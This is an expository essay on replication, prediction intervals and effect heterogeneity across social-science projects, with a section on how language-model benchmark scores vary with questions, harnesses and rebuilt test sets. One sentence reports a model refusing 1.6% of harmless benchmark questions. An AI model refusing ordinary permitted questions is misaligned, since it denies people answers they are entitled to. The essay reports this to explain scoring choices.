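Many replication projects check whether the repeat is statistically significant in the same direction as the original. This is a poor test of the original margin of error, since a repeat can miss significance just because its sample is small, and two significant estimates can differ widely. The right test is whether the repeat falls within the 95% prediction interval, which Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, show how to calculate even when the two studies differ in size. With standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the interval extends 1.96 × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) on either side of the original estimate, so a repeat falls outside it exactly when Bailey's *z* is above 1.96.

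The test is lenient when the original study is imprecise. Suppose an experiment finds a difference between two groups of 0.40 standard deviations of the outcome (Cohen's *d*), and the repeat has a standard error of 0.05. If the original standard error was 0.20, the prediction interval runs from just below 0 to 0.80, so a repeat that finds no effect passes. If the original standard error was 0.07, the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.57, and the same repeat falls well outside it and fails. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that 56 of 97 positive effects (58%) passed this test, and also notes that more uncertain original findings are harder to contradict.

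This leniency explains why two analyses of one project reached very different conclusions. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals, the same set Kunert used. According to the summary in *Reproducibility* (2025), 36% of the repeats were significant in the same direction, and the effects were about half their original size. In *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, Patil, Peng and Leek (2016) found that 77% of the repeats fell inside the 95% prediction intervals they calculated. They warned that many of the original studies were so imprecise that almost any repeat could fall inside their intervals. Even so, 23% of the repeats fell outside, rather than the expected 5%.

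### The SCORE results

In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published a larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, as part of SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. They retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. Half of the repeats were large enough to have at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

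| Test | Papers that passed | Expected if only the sample changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat significant in the same direction | 49% | Depends on the true effects |
| Repeat inside the original 95% confidence interval | 39% | Roughly 90% |
| Repeat inside the 95% prediction interval | 51% | 95% |

(The 90% is higher than the usual 83% because the repeats typically had two to three times as many observations as the originals.)

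For nearly half of the papers, the original and repeat results therefore differed by more than sampling error can explain. In Bailey's data, *z* was above 2 in 16% of particle physics pairs and 35% of pairs from interlaboratory tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the social sciences, because SCORE repeated only positive results.

About half the repeats failed because a typical repeat landed close to the lower edge of its prediction interval. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the repeats. With the median sample sizes of 206 and 545, the prediction interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.09 to 0.39. The original psychology project had a similar drop in effect size, but more of its repeats fell inside their intervals, probably because that project's original studies were less precise.

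SCORE used 13 definitions of replication success, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (*Evaluation of replication success*, 2026) tested several of these definitions under conditions like SCORE's and concluded that one original study and one repeat of typical size often contain too little information to judge a single finding reliably. The combined results from 164 papers are much stronger evidence than any one pair of studies.

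### How selection exaggerates effects

A repeat can disagree with the original even if the original standard error was correct and the true effect was the same in both studies, because significant results are more likely to be published.

Suppose a training course raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, and many teams test it, each with 89 people per group. The standard error is then 0.15, so an estimate must be above 0.294 to be significant in the right direction. About 27% of the teams get such an estimate by chance, and their estimates average 0.39. If only these teams publish, the average published estimate is nearly twice the true effect, even though every team's model is correct and 95% of all the teams' intervals contain 0.20.

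Suppose that other teams test courses that have no effect. Only 2.5% of these teams find a significant benefit, and their estimates average 0.35. Another team then repeats the published studies with 800 people per group, which gives a standard error of 0.05.

| | Effective course | Useless course | Published literature, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 on average |
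| Average published estimate | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Repeat significant in the same direction | 98% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Repeat inside the 95% prediction interval | 91% | 30% | 60% |

For the effective course, selection nearly doubles the estimate but hardly affects the prediction-interval test. The useless courses account for most of the failures. Half the published studies would concern useless courses if teams tested about eleven useless courses for every effective one. That ratio could be lower if flexible analysis produced extra false positives.

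The last column closely resembles SCORE: half of the repeats are significant, many fall outside their intervals, and the average effect drops by about three-quarters. But the example contains no variation between studies, so a low replication rate is not by itself evidence that effects vary from place to place.

In SCORE, 80% of papers had a smaller effect in the repeat than in the original. If effects simply varied between studies, repeats would be larger about as often as smaller. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) reports that combined estimates from the published literature also differ from large preregistered replications in a consistent direction. Van Aert and colleagues reanalysed the SCORE data with methods that correct the original study for selection, and their combined estimates were much closer to the repeats than to the originals.

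### Variation that remains without selection

To measure how much effects vary, researchers need studies that will be reported whatever the outcome. One such project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), repeated tests of 28 published findings using protocols fixed in advance, and ran each test in about half of 125 samples. The samples included 15,305 participants in total, from 36 countries and territories.

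Fifteen of the 28 findings were significant in the original direction, and the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15. But the laboratories agreed fairly well. For 17 of the findings, the variation between their results was consistent with chance under a standard test, and only one finding had a between-sample standard deviation above 0.20. Effects that failed to replicate in one laboratory generally failed in the others too, so an unlucky choice of participants is unlikely to explain the failures.

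Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, collected such evidence on three sources of variation. To isolate the effect of the *population*, they used projects that ran one protocol in many places. For the *design*, they used experiments that randomly assigned people from one pool to different ways of testing the same hypothesis. For the *analysis*, they used projects in which several teams tested a hypothesis on the same data.

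They expressed the result as a factor *H*, by which the standard error must grow to include the extra variation:

*H* = √((σ² + τ²)/σ²)

Here σ is the within-study standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of true effects between studies. An *H* of 1 means no extra variation, and an *H* of 2 means the standard error should be twice as large.

| What varied | Number of estimates | Median *H* | Range of *H* | Median τ, in Cohen's *d* |
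|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 0.06 |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | Not available |

*Competition and moral behavior*, one of the design experiments, used 45 designs from different research teams to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The sum of squared standardized deviations was 181, whereas chance alone would give about 44. The Birge ratio was therefore 2.0, even though the participants came from the same pool and the researchers had planned this test in advance.

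*H* depends on sample size, because a larger study reduces σ but not τ. The medians of τ are therefore easier to apply to a new study. With the 89 people per group of the training example, and then with 800, they give:

| | Standard error 0.15 | Standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| *H* for a new population | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| 95% intervals that contain the average effect over populations | 93% | 79% |
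| *H* for a new design | 1.83 | 4.71 |
| 95% intervals that contain the average effect over designs | 72% | 32% |

So an ordinary confidence interval from a small experiment is a reasonable guide to what the same experiment would find elsewhere, if selection hasn't distorted it, but a poor guide to what a different experiment on the same hypothesis would find. Adding participants makes the mismatch with different experiments worse, as with the melting-point laboratories.

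The figures also suggest that differences between populations explain little of the SCORE result. For the typical SCORE pair, a between-population standard deviation of 0.06 would lower the share of repeats inside the prediction interval from 95% to about 92%, but the observed share was 51%. SCORE's repeats also differed from the originals in timing and sometimes in materials, so the allowance for differences between studies should be somewhat larger. But these differences would still have to shift most effects downward to produce the observed pattern, and selection produces that shift without further assumptions.

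These estimates are rough. The design figures come from only two papers and the analysis figures from three, and almost all the studies are from psychology. Removing two outlying analyses lowers the highest *H* from 12.69 to 2.72. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* that the population figure may be too low for other settings, because the samples came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Critics of the projects with several teams of analysts say that vague research questions inflate the disagreement.

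SCORE also tested how much results depend on the analysis, by having independent researchers reanalyse the data behind published claims. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, and 57% came within 0.20. But 74% led to the same conclusion as the original, so analysts disagreed much more about the size of an effect than about whether there was one.

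Extra variation also weakens the evidence from a significant result. Holzmeister and colleagues consider a hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true and a study with a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Without extra variation, a significant result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 88.5%. If *H* is 2, the probability rises to only 49.2%, because a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% then produces false positives about 33% of the time. The 49.2% is the probability that the hypothesis holds on average over populations, designs and analyses. The result may still be sound for the one version the researchers tested.

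### What a replication rate describes

Researchers can't use yes-or-no verdicts to measure how much experiments differ, but Buzbas and Devezer also ask what more repetitions would achieve if researchers did know this. A theory rarely specifies every detail of an experiment, so researchers choose the participants, stimuli, instruments and procedure. Each set of choices may have its own replication rate. Repeating the experiment with only one set measures the rate for that set, but researchers usually want the average rate over all the sets the theory allows.

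Let μ be that average rate, *m* the number of repetitions in the series, and ρ the correlation between their outcomes that comes from sharing one set of choices. The variance of the observed rate is

μ(1 − μ) × [1/*m* + ρ(*m* − 1)/*m*]

As *m* grows, the first term in the brackets disappears and the second approaches ρ. If μ is 50% and ρ is 0.10, the standard deviation of the observed rate never drops below √(0.25 × 0.10), or about 16 percentage points. 100 repetitions are then about as precise as 9 independent ones, and 274 are about as precise as 10. Shared polling errors have the same effect. In the Senate example above, half of the variance is shared, so even 100 polls are only about as precise as two independent ones.

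The uncertainty can make opposite findings hard to tell apart. Suppose one finding has an average replication rate of 80% and another has 20%, and researchers repeat each 50 times. With exact repetitions, the observed rates would almost always lie between 70% and 90% for the first finding and between 10% and 30% for the second. If ρ is 0.15, the ranges widen to 46–100% and 0–54%, which overlap.

These calculations don't apply directly to SCORE's published rate. The values of ρ are hypothetical, and Buzbas and Devezer call the shared-choices model an idealization, because real projects make new choices for almost every experiment. If those choices are independent, the uncertainty about the average rate shrinks as usual with more studies. SCORE's 49% can then be a fairly precise summary of its mixture of papers and methods, though it is not the replication rate of any particular finding. The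 limit from shared choices matters most when many laboratories repeat one finding with the same materials, as in the memory experiments that all used one video of a robbery.

When designs vary, larger samples can't make every repeat agree. Suppose an effect averages 0.20 across designs, with the standard deviation of 0.23 that Holzmeister and colleagues found. Suppose also that a repeat succeeds if its estimate is positive. By Buzbas and Devezer's formula, 77% of repeats with new designs would succeed with 89 people per group, and 81% would succeed with unlimited participants. If the effect were the same in every design, these figures would be 91% and 100%.

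## Do benchmark scores hold when the test is rebuilt?

Developers compare machine-learning systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A benchmark costs far less to repeat than a drug trial or a measurement of *G*, so researchers can directly measure how much a score changes when they alter the test.

The usual score is the proportion *p* of *n* questions that a system answers correctly, and its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

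That interval applies to a repeat of the test in which the same model answers 500 other questions from the same pool, while the question writers, prompt wording, scoring rule and software around the model stay the same. The pool is usually imaginary, since hardly anyone picks benchmark questions at random from a larger collection. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this assumption explicit by imagining an unseen "super-population" of questions, which amounts to treating the questions as a random factor.

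### Running the test again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A score therefore depends both on which questions are in the test and on luck in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The choice of question then contributes a variance of 1/12 per question, and luck contributes 1/6. For a test of 500 questions, the score has these standard deviations, in percentage points:

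| How the model answers | Same questions again | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with the usual randomness | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Many times, taking the average | Close to 0 | 1.3 |
| Once, with the randomness switched off | 0 | 2.2 |

Some developers switch the randomness off to get a steadier score. In the example, the model then always gets a question right if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Every rerun gives the same score, but the score on new questions varies as much as before. Miller advises developers to leave the randomness unchanged and average several answers to each question, which makes the score more precise.

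### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage of text or translations of one question into several languages. A model that misinterprets a passage tends to get all the questions about it wrong. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which add a term for how strongly scores within a group vary together. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On a multilingual mathematics test the figures were 1.62 and 0.86, but on another reading test the two errors hardly differed.

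Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when a test draws the same number of problems from fewer sources. The data came from GSM-Symbolic, a rebuilt version of a school mathematics benchmark in which each template produces many variants of one problem. Qiu had a small language model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and compared each score with the score over the whole collection:

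| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the overall score | The same, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the real variation more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, as in a cluster bootstrap, helps until few templates are left. Qiu found the extreme case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one project, none of the intervals from resampling projects contained the overall score, because there were no other projects to draw from.

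Qiu takes the missing information from other data. The correlation between variants of a template, estimated from 15 other original questions, was 0.74. With ten variants per template, the formula used earlier for pupils in classes then gives a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. Widening the ordinary intervals by such factors raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with grouped problems. On SWE-bench, using the results of ten earlier systems raised coverage to 94% or 95%. The correction worked less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. It also applies only to new draws from the same collection. Every template in GSM-Symbolic is based on one of 100 original questions, so the intervals don't apply to a test that other people write from scratch.

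### Small benchmarks

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that an average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on the theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with known accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

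The problem is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample also contains 20 correct answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. Both give a lower limit of 84% for a score of 20 out of 20. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups and found that clustered standard errors failed on small tests too.

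### The same puzzles with different software

The set-up can change a score much more than any of these corrections. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, runs it with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a game. In the standard harness, only the notes a model saves carry over between moves. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

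ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of one model in both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A perfect score means the results don't vary between games, so the usual formula would give an error bar of zero, even though the same model scored about 30 points lower with the standard harness.

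OpenAI had examined the cause in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed both settings.

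OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable for readers who want to know how those products will perform. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it compares all models through the same minimal interface, and it now publishes both scores. The two harnesses measure different things. Switching between them changes a fixed factor, which makes the new test an extension in Machery's terms, so the gap between the scores is not a failed replication. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the harnesses.

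### Asking for sixteen correct answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) varied the questions instead. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model answered every question six times.

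The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. But they averaged only 86% on the main measure, the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

Most of this drop comes from the stricter measure. A model that is right 98% of the time on one try will get all sixteen tries right less often, even if the test stays the same. The table breaks the drop into steps for three of the models. The fourth column shows what the last column would be if failures on the four questions in a family were independent.

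| Model | One correct answer | Four correct answers to one question | All sixteen, if questions were independent | All sixteen, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops very little when the same questions are repeated, because the model usually fails the same ones every time. The score drops by about five points on other questions in the same family. A developer who only reran the original questions would therefore get a poor estimate of how often the model fails on slightly different ones.

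Testing whether the score itself repeats requires the same measure on the originals and the variants. Kelly and colleagues compared each of the top 12 models' chance of giving four correct answers to one question across the two sets, and found differences of at most 4.5 points. The scores therefore held up fairly well, but this was a less demanding test than an independent rebuild, because the same team wrote both sets and kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had failed it. This selection also makes the benchmark harder than a random collection of easy questions, so its failure rates don't carry over to everyday use.

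The failures were mostly specific to particular questions. Among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. But different models tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few failures. A model's result on one question is therefore weak evidence of whether it has the skill being tested.

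Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, arguing that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. Counting them as correct would have raised its score for all sixteen answers from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

In all these cases, the people who ran the new test worked from the old questions or their templates. A full external replication requires collecting new questions. The best-known example is an older one from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images.

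Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set. The original test set has 50,000 images and the new one has 10,000, so sampling error in the difference has a standard deviation of about half a point. The drop is over 20 times as large, which would be an extreme disagreement even among Bailey's physical measurements. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

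The models' ranking stayed largely the same on the new images, and an improvement on the old test went with a slightly larger improvement on the new one. If almost a decade of tuning against the original images had fitted the models to that particular test, the newest models should have gained little or nothing on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. A small change in the recipe supports this. Paid workers had checked whether each photograph matched its label, and when the team used only the photographs on which workers agreed most, average accuracy was about 2 points above the original. A recipe may leave open how strictly the workers must agree, and no error bar computed from the original images could allow for that.

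### Comparing two models

The harder images lowered all the models' scores by roughly the same amount, so the drop mostly cancels when two models are compared. An internal error bar is therefore much more useful for the difference between two models than for either score.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions. A gets 400 right (80%) and B gets 415 (83%). Both are right on 380, only A on 20 and only B on 35. Miller recommends computing the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences, which here is 1.5 points. The 95% interval for B's lead is 3 points plus or minus 2.9, so it just excludes zero. If the models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and a 3-point gap would be weak evidence that B is better. The *paired* comparison is more precise because questions that are hard for both models no longer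 add to the uncertainty.

That interval is enough for choosing between A and B on more questions of this kind, with this set-up, provided the questions are numerous and not bunched in a few groups. The interval of about 3 points either side of B's 83% is little help in predicting how often B will be right on new tasks. If somebody rebuilt the test and both models lost 12 points, as is typical of ImageNet, B would score 71%, far outside its interval, but would still lead A by 3 points.

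Even B's lead depends on both models losing about the same amount. On ImageNet, the losses differed by up to 3 points between models, which is as large as B's lead. They could differ far more with a new harness, since a model may depend heavily on a feature that only one of the harnesses provides. Running both models with the new harness would show how much of B's lead remains, which the 500 original answers can't show.

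## Should intervals be widened or read more modestly?

Researchers usually have to publish an interval before anyone has repeated the study. If they suspect variation that their data can't show, they can widen the interval to allow for that variation, or they can keep the same interval and claim less for it.

### Borrowing the variation from earlier studies

The standard way to widen an interval is a *random-effects* calculation, which treats a study's offset as a random draw from the offsets of many similar studies. Suppose that in case C, earlier comparisons showed that laboratories' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Adding the variances raises the standard error from 0.1 to 0.51 degrees, so the 95% interval for the true melting point widens from plus or minus 0.2 to plus or minus 1.0. The 95% prediction interval for the next laboratory's estimate is plus or minus 1.4.

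The widened interval is only as good as the borrowed figure. Suppose the figure comes from a few laboratories that each took 100 readings of another compound. The scatter of their averages is an estimate of the 0.51, but a rough one if there are few laboratories. An analyst who ignores this and multiplies by the usual 1.96 gets intervals that are too narrow on average:

| Earlier laboratories | 95% intervals that contain the true melting point, using 1.96 | Multiplier needed | Typical interval with that multiplier |
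|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 4.30 | ±2.2 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.78 | ±1.4 |
| 10 | 92% | 2.26 | ±1.2 |
| 30 | 94% | 2.05 | ±1.0 |

With only three earlier laboratories, an honest interval is about eleven times as wide as the original one.

The analyst also has to decide which earlier studies are similar enough to use. Suppose a psychology experiment finds an effect of 0.30 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.05. If the analyst allows for the typical variation between populations in earlier studies (0.06), the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45. If the analyst instead allows for the typical variation between experimental designs (0.23), it runs from −0.16 to 0.76. The analyst can't use the data to choose between these figures, because the choice depends on what the researchers claim to have found.

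*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* tested forecasts based on published studies against two projects in which many laboratories repeated a finding about infants. ManyBabies 1 tested whether infants prefer the way adults talk to babies over ordinary adult speech, and ManyBabies 4 tested whether they prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. The simplest forecast for each laboratory used the average published effect and an interval based on the variation among the published studies.

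| | ManyBabies 1 | ManyBabies 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates behind the forecast | 51 | 138 |
| Laboratory estimates to predict | 104 | 33 |
| Average width of the 95% intervals (Cohen's *d*) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Laboratory estimates inside their intervals | 100% | 85% |
| Forecasts that were too high | 89% | 61% |

The same method produced intervals that were too narrow for ManyBabies 4 and too wide for ManyBabies 1. In ManyBabies 4, the laboratories followed one protocol with the same stimuli, yet their results varied more than expected from the published studies. In ManyBabies 1, the intervals contained every result even though nearly nine in ten forecasts were too high, which shows that intervals can have good coverage despite a consistent error in the forecasts.

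### Looking for disagreement within one dataset

In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) propose a way to widen the interval without using data from other studies. The analyst estimates the same quantity in several ways and uses the disagreement between the estimates. For example, researchers estimating a drug's effect from patient records could adjust for a different set of patient characteristics each time, where each set should be enough to make treated and untreated patients comparable.

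Jeong and Rothenhäusler model the data as coming from a distorted version of the population, in which many small groups are randomly over- or under-represented. They prove that such distortions multiply the variance of every average by the same unknown factor. Estimates that should agree then differ by more than sampling error can explain, and the factor can be estimated from the size of their disagreement.

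Suppose four analyses put the drug's effect at 4.6, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.7, each with a standard error of 0.2, and that their errors are uncorrelated. The average is 5.1, with an ordinary interval of plus or minus 0.2. But the four estimates have a standard deviation of 0.45, or 2.3 times what sampling error implies. The calibrated interval treats them like four separate readings. Dividing 0.45 by √4 and multiplying by 3.18, the *t* value for four readings, gives plus or minus 0.72. (Estimates from one dataset are usually correlated, so the method first converts them into uncorrelated combinations.)

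This is similar to a Birge ratio calculated within a single study. Like CODATA's factor for *G*, it multiplies the uncertainty instead of adding a term. Jeong and Rothenhäusler would still use a random-effects model if the analyst knows enough about how the estimates' biases are related.

The method's two main assumptions are that the distortions have no preferred direction and that all the estimates would agree without distortion or sampling error. Only knowledge of the subject can justify the second. If it is false, the interval is usually wider than necessary, which is a fairly safe error. Using many nearly identical analyses doesn't help, because they share the same weaknesses and make the calculation unstable.

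A thermometer's offset violates the assumption about direction, because it moves every reading the same way. If the analyst in case C split the 100 readings into four groups, the group averages would differ only by sampling error. The calibrated interval would typically be about plus or minus 0.3 and would contain the true melting point about 42% of the time. The improvement over the original 30% comes only from the larger multiplier for four estimates, not from any information about the offset.

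### Do the participants explain the difference?

When a behavioural experiment fails to replicate, researchers often suggest that the new participants differed from the original ones. If measured differences between the participants explained most of the gap between the results, analysts could correct for them and would have little need for wider intervals.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, tested this explanation by reweighting the replication's participants to match the original group on measured characteristics, then checking whether the two results moved closer together.

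In one of their examples, 82 Dutch students watched a video of a car crash and then thought about it while looking at either a moving or a stationary dot. Those who followed the moving dot later answered, on average, 1.14 fewer questions about the crash correctly. When researchers in California repeated the experiment with 120 students, the difference was only 0.09. The Californian team suspected that depression explained the discrepancy, because over 13% of its students had moderate or severe depression scores and none of the Dutch students did. But matching the groups on depression, age, sex and initial reactions to the video barely changed the results. Another repeat in the Netherlands also found little or no effect, which counts against a cultural explanation.

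Another experiment tested whether watching a comedy clip makes people value future payments more. The original study found an increase of about $3, and the replication found a decrease of 6 cents. The second team thought the clip had failed to improve people's moods, partly because the comedian had since died. But the gap remained even after Jin and colleagues matched the two groups' reported moods. Selective publication or some unmeasured factor is a better explanation. These are only a few experiments, and the data in some comparisons were too noisy to identify any cause.

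Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined the question on a larger scale, using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They predicted the result at a new site from the characteristics of its participants and the full data from another site. Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained the new result too rarely. Adjusting for participants' characteristics didn't solve this, and sometimes made coverage worse because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

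The measured differences were still a rough guide to how large the unmeasured ones were. Suppose the participants at two sites differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations in age, education, income and political views. The root mean square of these differences is 0.21. After adjusting for the four characteristics, the analyst assumes that the average outcome still differs between the sites by up to 0.21 of its remaining standard deviation. Intervals based on this rule reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

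The rule works if many small chance differences in recruitment affect the measured and unmeasured characteristics about equally. Jin and colleagues limit it to projects in which every site tries to follow the same procedure. The rule may fail if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people, because that difference is deliberate and goes in one direction.

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, extend the approach to such cases by separating systematic differences from accidental ones. They correct for systematic differences by reweighting, for example by age if a hospital specialises in older patients. They treat accidental differences, such as those due to local referral patterns, as extra variance. On three datasets from multiple sites, this reduced the average squared error compared with reweighting alone, and it improved coverage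 where reweighting alone gave intervals that were too narrow. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics measured at both places.

### Errors that point in one direction

A random-effects interval is centered on the original estimate, which makes sense if the offset is as likely to be positive as negative. The interval doesn't allow for an error that all the studies share.

The choice of sites can cause such an error. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that a randomized trial can estimate the effect correctly at its own sites and still give a biased estimate for other places. If researchers test a teaching method mainly in well-run schools, for instance, the results can't show how much worse it would work elsewhere. The paper proposes choosing sites in advance to limit the error from the worst such difference between the trial sites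 and other places.

Analysts who suspect a particular error can use *bias analysis*, a method that epidemiologists developed for problems such as unmeasured risk factors and misdiagnosed patients. They describe the suspected error with an explicit probability distribution and simulate its effect. Suppose the melting-point laboratory's estimate is 80.5 degrees, and the staff learn that thermometers of this make read between 0 and 0.6 degrees too high, with all values in that range equally likely. The analyst then takes these steps:

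1. Draw an offset between 0 and 0.6 and subtract it from 80.5.
2. Add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, to represent the limited number of readings.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the central 95% of the results.

The resulting interval runs from about 79.8 to 80.6. The random-effects interval runs from 79.5 to 81.5 and is still centered on a value that is probably too high. Bias analysis corrects the estimate as well as the width, but its result depends on an assumed distribution that can't be checked against the readings. If the thermometers read too low, the correction makes the estimate worse. At least other researchers can see the assumption and replace it.

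The ManyBabies forecasts show how much an outside figure can help. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* corrected them by assuming that significant positive results were 4.7 times as likely to be published as other results, a figure from many other studies of child development. This is a simple bias analysis that uses a single value instead of a distribution. In ManyBabies 1, the correction reduced the gap between the published average and the laboratories' average from 0.36 to 0.06, and the share of forecasts that were too high from 89% to 53%. The intervals also became narrower.

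When the researchers instead estimated publication bias from the 51 published results alone, the correction raised the average effect from 0.69 to 0.92, even though the laboratories found only about half the uncorrected figure. In ManyBabies 4, assuming the same bias of 4.7 made little difference, and coverage stayed at 85%. A bias estimate borrowed from other studies can therefore be unsuitable, just as a borrowed variance can.

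### Claiming less

Some statisticians would rather change what researchers say about their intervals than widen them. Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2019), in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*, argue that the usual interpretation gives a single study too much authority. An interval depends on every assumption in the model, including unstated ones, such as that the equipment worked and that the researchers didn't select which results to report. Since every study has some false assumptions, Amrhein and colleagues consider it unrealistic to claim that a 95% interval has 95% coverage.

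They recommend calling it a *compatibility interval*, meaning the range of values that fit the data reasonably well if the model is right. The melting-point laboratory would report that values from 80.3 to 80.7 are the most compatible with its readings, assuming the thermometer has no offset. Values outside the interval may be compatible with the readings under a different model.

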